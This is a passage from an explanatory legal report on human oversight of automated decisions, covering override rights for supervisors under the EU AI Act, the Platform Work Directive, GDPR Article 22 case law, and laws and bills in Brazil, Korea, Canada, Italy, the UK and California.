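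The bill has still not advanced since the elections. The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) found in the Chamber's record on 5 November that the committee was still waiting for Ribeiro's opinion and had no date for a vote. By early December, there had been no opinion or vote. Most of the law would take effect 730 days after publication, so even if Brazil published it in January 2027, the supervision duties would not start until January 2029.

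Ribeiro argued at a conference on 11 November that people cannot delegate their own responsibilities to machines, according to Correio Braziliense's *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro* (2026). That could support a return to final human determination. But he also called for flexible rules that can be updated often, which suggests that he will leave the details to regulators, as the Senate did.

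In June 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a separate bill on the rights of AI consumers. According to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026), the bill includes a right to human review of automated decisions. If it becomes law, it could undo part of the 2019 veto, whether or not Bill 2338 passes.

### Korea, Canada and Colorado

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It sets extra duties for businesses that offer "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that may significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights in fields such as health care, hiring, lending and public services. Article 34 requires businesses that offer such systems, or products based on them, to take measures including risk management planning, user protection, and management and supervision by people. The article does not specify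 what those people must be able to do.

Article 34 is even more general than Brazil's Senate text. Its wording would allow a company to count a manager's reading of monthly statistics as supervision. The penalties are also mild. The Act sets no direct fine for failing to supervise a system. The government must first order the company to comply, and the fine for ignoring that order is at most 30 million won, or roughly 20,000 dollars. Pacheco's bill would have allowed fines of up to 50 million reais for each violation.

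Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, is much more precise but covers only federal departments. Before using a system to make or support an administrative decision, a department answers a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. Effects are minor, brief and reversible at Level I, serious and hard to reverse at Level III, and irreversible at Level IV. Systems at Levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

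This is close to Pacheco's Article 11, but it adds a method for working out when the rule applies. If the benefits office were a Canadian department and its questionnaire answers treated a wrongful suspension as a short delay that back pay puts right, the software could suspend claims by itself. If the office counted lost homes and untreated illness, a handler would have to decide. Departments assess their own systems, which gives them a reason to be optimistic about the effects.

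An official who makes the final decision can depart from the system's recommendation but may still have to use the system, because the directive's rule on final decisions does not require a way to work without it.

Colorado's 2024 AI law required human review only on appeal, after a decision had been made. It covered consequential decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and government services. When a high-risk system contributed to a decision against someone, the deployer had to explain the reasons and let the person correct inaccurate data. The deployer also had to offer an appeal, with human review if technically feasible, unless an appeal was not in the person's best interest, for example because a delay could endanger their life. Legislators postponed the law in 2025 and revised it in 2026, so the 2024 wording is a useful model of this approach but no longer shows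 what deployers in Colorado must do.

### A person before the decision or after it

Suppose the benefits software wrongly recommends 1,000 suspensions in a year. If a handler must confirm each one and catches half of the mistakes, 500 people never miss a payment. If the office instead suspends claims automatically and reviews them on request, and one person in ten appeals, even a perfect reviewer can help only 100 people, all of whom have already gone without money. These figures are invented, and a careless handler would catch far fewer than half, but a reviewer who acts only on request cannot correct a mistake that nobody reports.

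The people who appeal are also unlikely to be a fair sample, because appealing takes time, confidence and some grasp of what went wrong. A seriously ill person may have none of these. A rejected job applicant often doesn't know that software ranked them, and by the time they find out, the employer has filled the post.

Review has strengths that supervision lacks. The reviewer hears from the claimant, who may have a doctor's letter that was never in the file. The office can choose a reviewer who did not make the original decision and has no reason to defend it. Review is also far cheaper because the office pays only for disputed cases, which attracts lenders and other businesses that make huge numbers of small decisions. But review usually deals with one case at a time, and a reviewer who restores a benefit has no power, as a reviewer, to stop the software from repeating the mistake in other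 cases.

Review on request may be enough for a decision that the office can fully undo within days. When the harm is hard to reverse, a person needs to act beforehand, as Pacheco's Article 11 required and Canada's directive still requires at its higher levels. The Senate's exception for disproportionate effort is poorly suited to such harm because it depends on how much work supervision would take. It could apply to a system with irreversible effects just because the system handles many cases.

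A badly worded law can also make people lose the right to a review when a person is added to the decision process. Brazil's data protection law grants a review only of decisions based solely on automated processing. If the benefits office adds a handler who confirms each suspension, the claimant may lose that right, even if the handler hardly looks at the file. Pacheco's bill avoided this by extending review to recommendations and predictions. Colorado's 2024 law avoided it by covering systems that were a substantial factor in a decision, whether or not a person had signed it.

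## Whether the supervisor has a right to use the power

The software may let a case handler at the benefits office override an output, but the handler's manager may mark down anyone who does. The AI Act puts duties on the software company and the office, but it gives the handler no express right to override an output or express protection from discipline for doing so. EU law on app-based work protects people who override automated decisions, and American legislators have tried to protect nurses and doctors in the same way.

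### Four things people call a right

In 1913 the American legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld pointed out that lawyers used the word "right" for four different legal positions:

| Position | Definition | What it would mean for the case handler |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Someone else owes you a duty | The office owes the handler a duty to allow overrides, or not to punish them |
| Liberty | You have no duty to do otherwise | The handler breaks no duty, even to the employer, by overriding |
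| Power | You can change a legal position by your own act | When the handler enters "pay", the office owes the claimant money |
| Immunity | Someone else cannot change your legal position | The office cannot take away the handler's authority |

A supervisor can have the power to override an output without being at liberty to use it. For example, a handler who enters "pay" against a manager's instructions may bind the office to pay the claimant and still get a warning for disobedience. This combination is bad for oversight, because the log shows a successful override while the handler learns not to try another.

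Most of the abilities listed in Article 14, from declining use to stopping the system, are not powers in Hohfeld's sense because they don't change anyone's legal position. Pressing a stop button, for example, only halts a program. A handler who enters "pay" does change the claimant's legal position, but only because administrative law and the office's own rules let handlers decide claims.

### What the AI Act gives the handler

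Article 14 requires the provider to supply a system that supervisors are "enabled" to override. Article 26(2), in the European Commission's text, requires the office to choose supervisors with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Both duties help the handler, but that does not mean they are owed to the handler. Drivers must stop at red lights, for example, but a bystander who sees a driver run one cannot sue over it. The AI Act relies mainly on public authorities for enforcement. Under Article 85 anyone, including the handler, may complain to the market surveillance authority, but the Act does not expressly empower the authority to cancel a disciplinary warning.

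A handler could still argue that Article 26(2) creates a claim. EU regulations apply directly in national courts, and in 2002 the Court of Justice held in *Muñoz* that a fruit trader must be able to sue a competitor for breaking EU quality rules. By analogy, the duty to give supervisors authority would lose much of its force if supervisors could not enforce it. But oversight under Article 14 is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights from the system's risks, so a claimant is a more natural plaintiff than a handler who received a bad appraisal. No court has had to decide this, since the duty does not apply until December 2027.

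The Act leaves the handler at liberty to depart from the output, but the employment contract might require the handler to follow it, and Article 26(3) gives employers a good deal of room. According to the European Commission's text, the duty to assign supervisors does not affect the "deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities" for implementing the provider's oversight measures. The office could therefore make its team leaders the supervisors and tell handlers to refer doubtful scores to them. That seems lawful if the team leaders have the training and time to look at the files. An arrangement in which nobody has authority would be much harder to defend, because employers are given this freedom in order to implement oversight.

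The Act gives the handler no immunity. The office can move them to other work at any time, provided someone suitable takes over.

The handler's best argument rests on the word "authority". Under a recital to the Act, supervisors need enough authority "to properly fulfil those tasks", and people who expect punishment for overriding are unlikely to fulfil them properly. The word "support" also helps the handler, since a reprimand is hard to reconcile with it. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that it proves compliance with Article 26(2). A chart can identify the supervisor, but it doesn't show how the company has treated supervisors who disagreed with the system.

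Even so, a court would probably hesitate to read full job protection into one word, because EU legislators had already written such a protection explicitly in the GDPR. Article 38(3) forbids an organisation to dismiss or penalise its data protection officer for performing the officer's tasks, or to give instructions on how to perform them. The AI Act contains nothing comparable for supervisors. The reason may be practical, since an organisation usually has one data protection officer but may have hundreds of supervisors, and few employers would accept hundreds of staff whom they cannot instruct. A narrower rule against punishing supervisors merely for overriding an output would have avoided that problem.

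### Whistleblowing and ordinary labour law

Article 87 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* reproduces with its recital, extends the EU's whistleblower rules to reports of infringements of the Act. Those rules, set out in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), protect people who report breaches of EU law. A handler who receives a warning after entering "pay" against 20 recommendations has overridden the system's outputs but has not reported a breach to anyone.

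The handler could report, as a whistleblower, that the office punishes overrides and so denies its supervisors the authority that Article 26(2) requires. If the handler had reasonable grounds to believe this and used a proper channel, the office could not lawfully retaliate for the report. In a dispute over later mistreatment, the office would have to prove that it acted for another reason. But the original warning was for the overrides, so it would stand unless the handler had another way to challenge it.

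According to the explanatory website artificialintelligenceact.eu, this protection applies from 2 August 2026 and covers anyone in a professional relationship with a company under the Act, provided that EU law governs the relationship. It is of little use to supervisors yet, because an office that punishes overrides does not breach Article 26 until that article applies.

Article 26(3) also preserves the deployer's other obligations under EU and national law, including labour law. In much of Europe an employer needs a fair reason to dismiss someone. A labour court might find that an instruction never to override conflicts with Article 26(2), and that disobeying it is therefore not a fair reason for dismissal. But a handler who wins such a case often gets compensation rather than the job back, and smaller penalties, such as a worse shift or a missed promotion, are harder to challenge. Germany's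 civil code covers these penalties, since it forbids employers to disadvantage employees for exercising their rights in a permissible way. This only helps, however, if overriding is one of the employee's rights, which is the point in dispute.

National legislators could settle whether the supervisor has this right. Article 2(11) of the AI Act lets member states keep or adopt laws that give workers more protection when employers use AI, and lets them encourage collective agreements that do the same. A union at the benefits office could ask for a clause that bars the office from disciplining a supervisor who overrides an output in good faith.

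### The Platform Work Directive

Companies that organise delivery or taxi work through apps often let software assign jobs, set pay and suspend accounts. The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) requires them to have people oversee these decisions. Under Article 10(2), those people must have the skills, training and authority they need, "including for overriding automated decisions". The company may not dismiss them, discipline them or otherwise treat them worse "where they exercise their functions".

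The protection in Article 10(2) gives the supervisor a claim in Hohfeld's sense, because the employer has a duty not to punish them. Recital 47 uses stronger wording, "the right to override automated decisions", but recitals only help courts interpret a law and do not create rights by themselves. The supervisor's authority and protection are binding because they are in Article 10(2). The supervisor still has no immunity, so the platform can reorganise the department for unrelated reasons.

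The same article requires platforms to provide enough staff for oversight and to evaluate the effects of automated decisions, with workers' representatives, at least every two years. If the oversight finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed a worker's rights, the platform must act to prevent such decisions in future, if necessary by changing the system or ceasing to use it. The National Law Review, comparing the two laws, notes that the directive's oversight rules go further than those of the AI Act.

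The job protection in Article 10(2) has gaps, though. It covers the people in charge of oversight and evaluation. Article 10(5) requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and a platform might give those decisions to somebody else. A manager who refuses to confirm the software's recommendation to drop a courier could then be unprotected, although Article 10(5) is meant to allow such refusals. A court could avoid this by treating the decision as part of oversight.

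The words "where they exercise their functions" will also cause disputes. They surely do not protect a dispatcher who restores a friend's account after a serious complaint. It is less clear whether they protect one who overrides honestly but is often wrong. The platform would say it dismissed that dispatcher for incompetence, and Article 10(2) does not settle who has to prove the reason for the dismissal.

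Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The Hungarian news site 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) reported that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had partly complied, and about ten other states had finished consultations or published work plans. In late November, eight governments, including Germany's, had not even published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026).

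The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* reports that the Commission urged governments on the day of the deadline to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Commission can now open infringement proceedings, which may end in fines. Human Rights Watch points out that Germany had to pay €34 million in 2025 for transposing the whistleblower directive late.

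The delay matters because an individual generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until national law incorporates it. A dispatcher in Milan should now be able to rely on the protection, while a colleague doing the same job in Berlin must rely on general labour law. The AI Act will eventually apply to both, since Annex III covers software that assigns tasks according to workers' behaviour or evaluates their performance. It will also apply to an ordinary warehouse with similar software, but the warehouse is not a digital labour platform, so its supervisors will have the Act's vaguer "authority" and no job protection from the directive.

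### Judges, doctors and officials in Italy

Italy's Law 132 of 2025, in force since 10 October 2025, protects some professionals who work with AI by reserving certain decisions for them. Under Article 15, where courts use AI, the judge always decides how to interpret and apply the law, how to assess facts and evidence, and what ruling to give. Article 7 treats AI in health care as support for prevention, diagnosis and treatment, and leaves the decision to doctors.

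Judges in Italy also have constitutional protection. They are subject only to the law, and only the High Council of the Judiciary can remove, suspend or transfer them, so a court administrator could not dismiss a judge for ignoring a sentencing tool. Doctors have much less protection. Article 7 bars a hospital from letting software make the final diagnosis, but not from giving worse shifts to a doctor who often disagrees with the software. The doctor would have to rely on labour law and on the profession's code of conduct, which requires clinical independence.

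Article 14 of the same law covers public administration, so it would apply to an Italian benefits office. Under it, AI may only support an official's work, and its use must respect the autonomy and decision-making power of the person, who remains solely responsible for the decision. This is a stronger statement of the handler's position than anything in the AI Act. But although the handler carries the responsibility, the article does not specifically protect them from a manager who dislikes how they use their autonomy.

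### American bills on health workers

The closest thing to an express right to override is the *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997), a US Senate bill that Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced on 9 October 2025. It covers AI that supports clinical decisions and defines an override as a decision contrary to the system's output. Employers would have to let health professionals override in a timely manner when, in their professional judgment, this is appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. Employers would also have to train staff in how and when to override, and set up a committee on which managers are not a majority.

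Section 201 forbids any adverse employment action against someone for overriding an output in line with these rules. Besides dismissal and demotion, adverse action includes a more burdensome schedule, a poor performance review, a retaliatory investigation and the loss of admitting privileges. Fines could reach $76,987 per violation and ten times that for repeat offenders.

The bill also prohibits employers from sharing data on how often a particular professional follows or departs from the system, with exceptions for informing patients and for legal proceedings. This would make it harder to turn override rates into a performance score, but the same data could reveal a nurse who accepts every output without looking. Employers could still review how the system performs, but that may not show who needs help.

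MeriTalk reported that Markey told a Senate hearing about nurses who cannot override clinical software without permission. The nurses' union National Nurses United supports the bill, but PolicySoup's *S. 2997 (119th) Bill Overview* lists it as still before the Senate health committee. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

California came closer to creating such a right when its legislature passed AB 2575 on 31 August 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September. The final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker in direct patient care "based solely on" the worker's override of, or reliance on, clinical decision software. Covering reliance as well was sensible, because otherwise a worried nurse might have felt safer overriding the software than agreeing with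 it. Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care and follow their employer's written policies, except any policy requiring them to accept the software's output.

An earlier version of the bill would have required employers to tell care workers that they were authorised to override an output whenever their judgment called for it, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026). The legislature dropped that requirement before the final vote and kept the ban on retaliation.

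Newsom said he vetoed the bill because the "solely" test was impractical and because the state's labor commissioner, who would have enforced the law, lacks the medical expertise to judge standards of care, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026). The objection to "solely" has some merit, though the word would probably have hurt workers more than hospitals. A hospital that dismissed a nurse for overriding the software and for arriving late twice could say that the override was not the only reason. The federal bill's "because" test is easier for a worker to meet.

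The point about expertise is weaker than it looks, because the bill did not require the commissioner to decide whether the worker had met the standard of care. Still, the commissioner would sometimes have had to judge whether a concern about a nurse's competence was genuine or a pretext, which is difficult without some medical knowledge. A panel of clinicians could have advised the commissioner.

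On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when software informs a patient's care. The new section does not ban retaliation. California's approach is therefore much like the AI Act's, with a duty on the organisation and no express protection for the person who overrides the output.

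Another new California law, SB 947, may help indirectly. From July 2027, it will stop employers from disciplining or dismissing someone based on software output alone, according to Holland & Knight. If a hospital's analytics program flagged a nurse for too many overrides, a person would have to corroborate the case with other evidence before acting on it.

### naviHealth and the one per cent target

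In 2020 the American insurer UnitedHealth Group bought naviHealth, whose program nH Predict compares a patient who has left hospital with about six million earlier patients to predict how many more days of care the patient will need. The newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered describes documents and earlier reporting by the news site STAT in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. According to this account, naviHealth set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days, and staff who missed it risked discipline, whatever the patient's doctor thought.

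If the program predicts a stay of 20 days, one per cent is about five hours. Even if staff only had to meet the target on average, an employee responsible for 100 such patients would have 20 extra days to share among them, and one patient who needed three more weeks would use up more than that.

In November 2023, families of patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle at 91. The insurer stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The complaint alleges that the company relied on a program called nH Predict to cut off care, and that only about 0.2% of patients who were denied coverage appealed, of whom about 90% won. The 90% covers only the denials that patients appealed, so it isn't the program's error rate, though people often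 quote it as one. Out of 100,000 denials, these figures would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and they would not show how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong.

UnitedHealth calls the allegations unfounded. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) quotes its position that only medical directors make coverage decisions, following Medicare's criteria, and that its clinical support team uses the tool to suggest care and help families plan. If accurate, this answers the charge that a program replaced the doctors, but it does not address the report about the target. A medical director may make the final decision with help from staff who have a strong reason to stay close to the prediction.

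In February 2025 the judge ruled that federal law displaced most of the claims, but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. The case now depends heavily on what the insurer promised. According to Chipman and Graham (2026) in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, the plaintiffs rely on plan documents stating that clinicians would make coverage decisions.

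UnitedHealth asked the court to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced medical directors in the named patients' cases. The court refused in September 2025, according to Becker's (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). On 9 March 2026, Becker's reported, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over documents, granting at least part of six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of request (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*).

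In May the court moved the deadlines for evidence and class certification. By August the parties were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence based on regulated insurance rates. The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) argued that it was too late to do so. The court had not yet certified a class or decided whether the allegations were true. Because the plaintiffs are patients, it may never need to decide what rights the staff had.

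The reported target is nevertheless a useful test of the European standard. The benefits office could adopt a similar one, requiring handlers' decisions to match the software's recommendations 99% of the time. Every "pay" a handler entered in the override field would still take effect, and the software company would probably have done what Article 14 requires of it. The office could argue that it has given every handler formal authority, that Article 26(3) lets it organise its own staff, and that any employer may set targets.

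This defence should fail. Article 14 describes a supervisor who can decide against the output "in any particular situation", and a handler who has used up the month's 1% cannot do that in the next case without risking their job. The target also makes the software's recommendation the standard for a correct decision, even though the supervisor is there because the recommendation may be wrong. Handlers in an office with such a rule are technically able to override the software, but it is hard to see how the office has given them the authority that Article 26(2) requires.

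A penalty after an override does not necessarily breach the Act. Handlers who have authority to decide can still be criticised for their decisions, and an office must be able to deal with a handler who approves obvious fraud. A fair test is whether the office would have punished the same mistake if the handler had made it by agreeing with the software. If a handler ignores a forged medical certificate, the penalty should be the same whether they overrode the software or agreed with it. A manager can apply this test by reviewing the evidence in a claim, but not by looking only at the override rate.

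If the office fails the test, the market surveillance authority can act against it once Article 26 applies. The dismissed handler would still have to persuade a labour court that the office's breach made the dismissal unfair. A dispatcher at a delivery platform could instead rely on the national law that implements Article 10(2), but only a few countries have such a law.

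## When human involvement counts as meaningful

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people against solely automated decisions, but the protection no longer applies once a human genuinely takes part. A benefits office can therefore change a claimant's legal position by having a case handler confirm the software's recommendation. The claimant gets a person's judgment in place of the lost protection only if the handler examines the claim rather than just clicking to confirm, so regulators and courts have had to work out which kinds of involvement count.

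### What a claimant can lose

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even under an exception, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The organisation must also disclose that it makes automated decisions and give meaningful information about the logic involved.

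If the office's software suspends sickness benefit by itself, the office needs a law that authorises such decisions and contains safeguards. Because the files include health data, it also needs either the claimants' explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law. If a handler really decides each case, Article 22 requires none of this. The rest of the GDPR still applies, including the duty to keep data accurate, and the claimant may have an ordinary administrative appeal. But an office that wants to avoid Article 22 has a reason to spend as little as possible on a handler who will still count as the decision-maker.

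### The test in the EU guidelines

The EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines on automated decisions in 2017 and revised them in 2018. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a Dutch consultation paper, quotes their warning that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement".

The guidelines also set out what meaningful oversight requires, and *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), restates these requirements. The person overseeing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data. The organisation should record how far a person takes part, and at what stage, in its data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people.

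In the guidelines' example of real involvement, a person considers a software recommendation alongside other factors before making the final decision. Routinely applying automatically generated profiles, with no actual influence on the result, does not count. The other factors matter because a handler who sees only a risk score has nothing to weigh against it, whatever authority their job description gives them.

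The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applied this test to AI in 2019, while the GDPR still covered the UK. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. If they routinely agree with it and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. Evidence of genuine assessment matters because a careful reviewer will also agree with accurate software most of the time.

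### A score that was already a decision

The EU's Court of Justice first ruled on Article 22 in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21). The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that supplies credit scores to lenders and other businesses.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

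The Court held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score in deciding whether to contract with someone, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Article 22 then prohibits the agency from producing the score unless an exception applies, and the person does not have to invoke the prohibition.

The Court found that the article's three conditions were met. There must be a decision, a term the Court read broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. The decision must rest solely on automated processing, as scoring plainly did. It must also affect the person significantly, and here the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refused consumers with an insufficient score.

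The Court also worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not, because it lacked the information. In 2025, the Court added in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that people in this position can require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

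Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends heavily on the referring court's description of how lenders behave. SCHUFA described their behaviour quite differently, and another court with better evidence about lenders might reach a different conclusion about the same score. The Court also did not define "strongly". Refusal in almost all cases is enough, but it is unclear whether refusal in 70% of cases would be.

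The Court did not examine what any bank employee had done with OQ's application. A person can therefore sign the final refusal after another company has already made the legally relevant decision. The implications for the benefits office are less clear. It runs the software itself and could explain both the score and the suspension, so much of the gap that troubled the Court would not exist there. Still, if handlers suspended almost every claim marked "suspend", the Court's broad notion of a decision would give the claimant a good argument that the recommendation was one.

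### Reviewing matches in passenger data

The Court of Justice had looked much more closely at the reviewer's work in June 2022, in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19). The case concerned the EU's Passenger Name Record Directive, under which airlines send booking data to a national unit. The unit's software compares the data with police databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights association challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive, and Belgium's Constitutional Court asked whether the directive itself was compatible with fundamental rights.

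The Court upheld the directive, but only on a narrow reading. The directive required staff to review every match individually by non-automated means, and it barred authorities from taking a seriously adverse decision based solely on the automated processing. The Court read these rules as substantive requirements, partly because the software was so often wrong. In 2018 and 2019, individual review showed that at least five out of six people flagged were false matches. At that rate, a unit that confirmed 600 matches without reviewing them would wrongly refer at least 500 people to the police.

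Member states must therefore give reviewers clear and precise rules. The unit needs objective criteria that its staff can use to check whether a match is correct and whether the processing was discriminatory, and it must keep records of the review. The unit may pass a match on only if the review produces a reasonable suspicion. Where appropriate, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's result to the software's.

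The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that could change the assessment criteria without human intervention. It reasoned that if nobody can tell why a program matched a traveller, the traveller cannot effectively challenge the match.

This ruling interprets a security directive, so it does not settle what Article 22 requires of a bank or a benefits office. It is still the best judicial description of a proper review. The guidelines require a reviewer who can change the result, and the Court also required the organisation to tell reviewers what would be a good reason to change it. Many offices skip this step. A handler told only to "use your judgment" about a fraud score may well feel that it is safest to accept the score.

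### Uber and Ola

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One concerned drivers in the UK and Portugal whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour, and that employees on a specialist risk team had investigated and made the decisions. The district court had accepted this argument in 2021.

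The Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement was much more than a symbolic act. Uber had not adequately explained, for example, what qualifications and knowledge the employees had. The account closures also had a significant effect on people who earned their living through the app, so the court treated the closures as solely automated decisions and the drivers were entitled to information about the logic behind them.

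Uber lost largely because it failed to prove that its team in Kraków had investigated carefully. The team may have done so, but Uber, unlike the drivers, knew what its employees had done, so it was reasonable to expect the company to produce the evidence. Any organisation that relies on human involvement to stay outside Article 22 should expect to be asked for similar evidence.

The other two cases were about transparency. The court found that Article 22 covered automated processes such as assigning rides, setting prices and calculating the probability that a driver was committing fraud. The companies could not withhold information about these processes simply by calling it a trade secret. Each output affected a driver less than losing an account would, but together they largely determined the driver's income.

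### The UK's definition

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, added the word "meaningful" to British legislation. A decision is now solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling.

The section does not define "meaningful". The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from March, lists five criteria. The person should:

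- review the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The list is not exhaustive, and the reviewer should apply it to every decision. Spot checks are not enough because they leave some people's cases unchecked. The review must come before the organisation applies the decision, and the organisation should record how the reviewer took part. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as meaningful involvement.

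One of the draft's examples sets a rather low bar for meaningful involvement. A clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and a human resources manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful without describing what the manager checked. That may be fine for lateness, which a manager can verify in a minute, but an office could not safely follow the example when reviewing a fraud score built from dozens of variables.

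The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* also distinguishes involvement from intervention. Involvement happens while an organisation is making a decision and helps determine whether the rules apply. Intervention is a safeguard afterwards, when someone asks for a person to review a solely automated decision, so even a good appeals process does not make the original decision any less automated.

The definition of meaningful human involvement matters less in the UK than in the EU, because the UK now allows most solely automated decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the regulator describing a change from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". People must be given information about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Sensitive data is still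 more tightly restricted, so a British office that decided sickness benefit claims automatically would need either explicit consent or both a legal basis and a substantial public interest.

The same section sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision. On a literal reading, an override button that nobody presses would be enough to stop a decision from counting as entirely automated. Elsewhere, the requirement that human involvement be "meaningful" prevents this result.

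Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. This could give organisations useful certainty, but it could also let a government count a quick glance as meaningful involvement to save money on a programme.

The ICO's guidance on automated decisions is not yet final. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the final version was due in summer 2026 and that a statutory code, which courts must take into account, should take effect no earlier than 2027. In late November, Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* still described the guidance as forthcoming. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, which the guidance could help correct.

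### California's definition

California's privacy agency completed its own rules in September 2025. They cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making. Substantial replacement means that a business uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved under the rules, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

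Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, such as decisions about lending, housing, jobs or health care, must comply by 1 January 2027. They must give people notice beforehand, explain the technology's role on request, and generally either let people opt out or let them appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

An earlier draft of the rules also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, for instance by producing a score that served as a key factor, but the agency dropped this provision in 2025. The rules therefore don't cover a business whose reviewers meet the three requirements, even if the score strongly influences most decisions. Under the SCHUFA ruling, Article 22 might still apply to a European company in a similar position.

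The rules do not apply to public bodies, such as a California benefits office. The underlying privacy law also exempts personal information covered by the federal financial privacy statute, which includes much of what banks collect about borrowers.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in the data protection part of its Digital Omnibus package. That part is separate from the AI Act amendments that came into force in July 2026. The proposal would have turned the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions into a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also have widened the exception for contracts. According to a recital in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a human could have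 taken it.

The proposal would have kept the word "solely" but made it less important. The 2018 guidelines interpret necessity strictly, so a bank that could use a less intrusive method can hardly call full automation necessary. Under the proposal, a bank with plenty of loan officers could still have automated its loan decisions, and would have had less reason to claim falsely that a person was reviewing them. Applicants would have kept the right to human intervention afterwards.

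The Council seems to have abandoned the idea early. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, found that the first compromise text appeared to remove the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* summarises the GDPR amendments in that position, from the treatment of pseudonymised data to breach notifications, and includes none on automated decisions.

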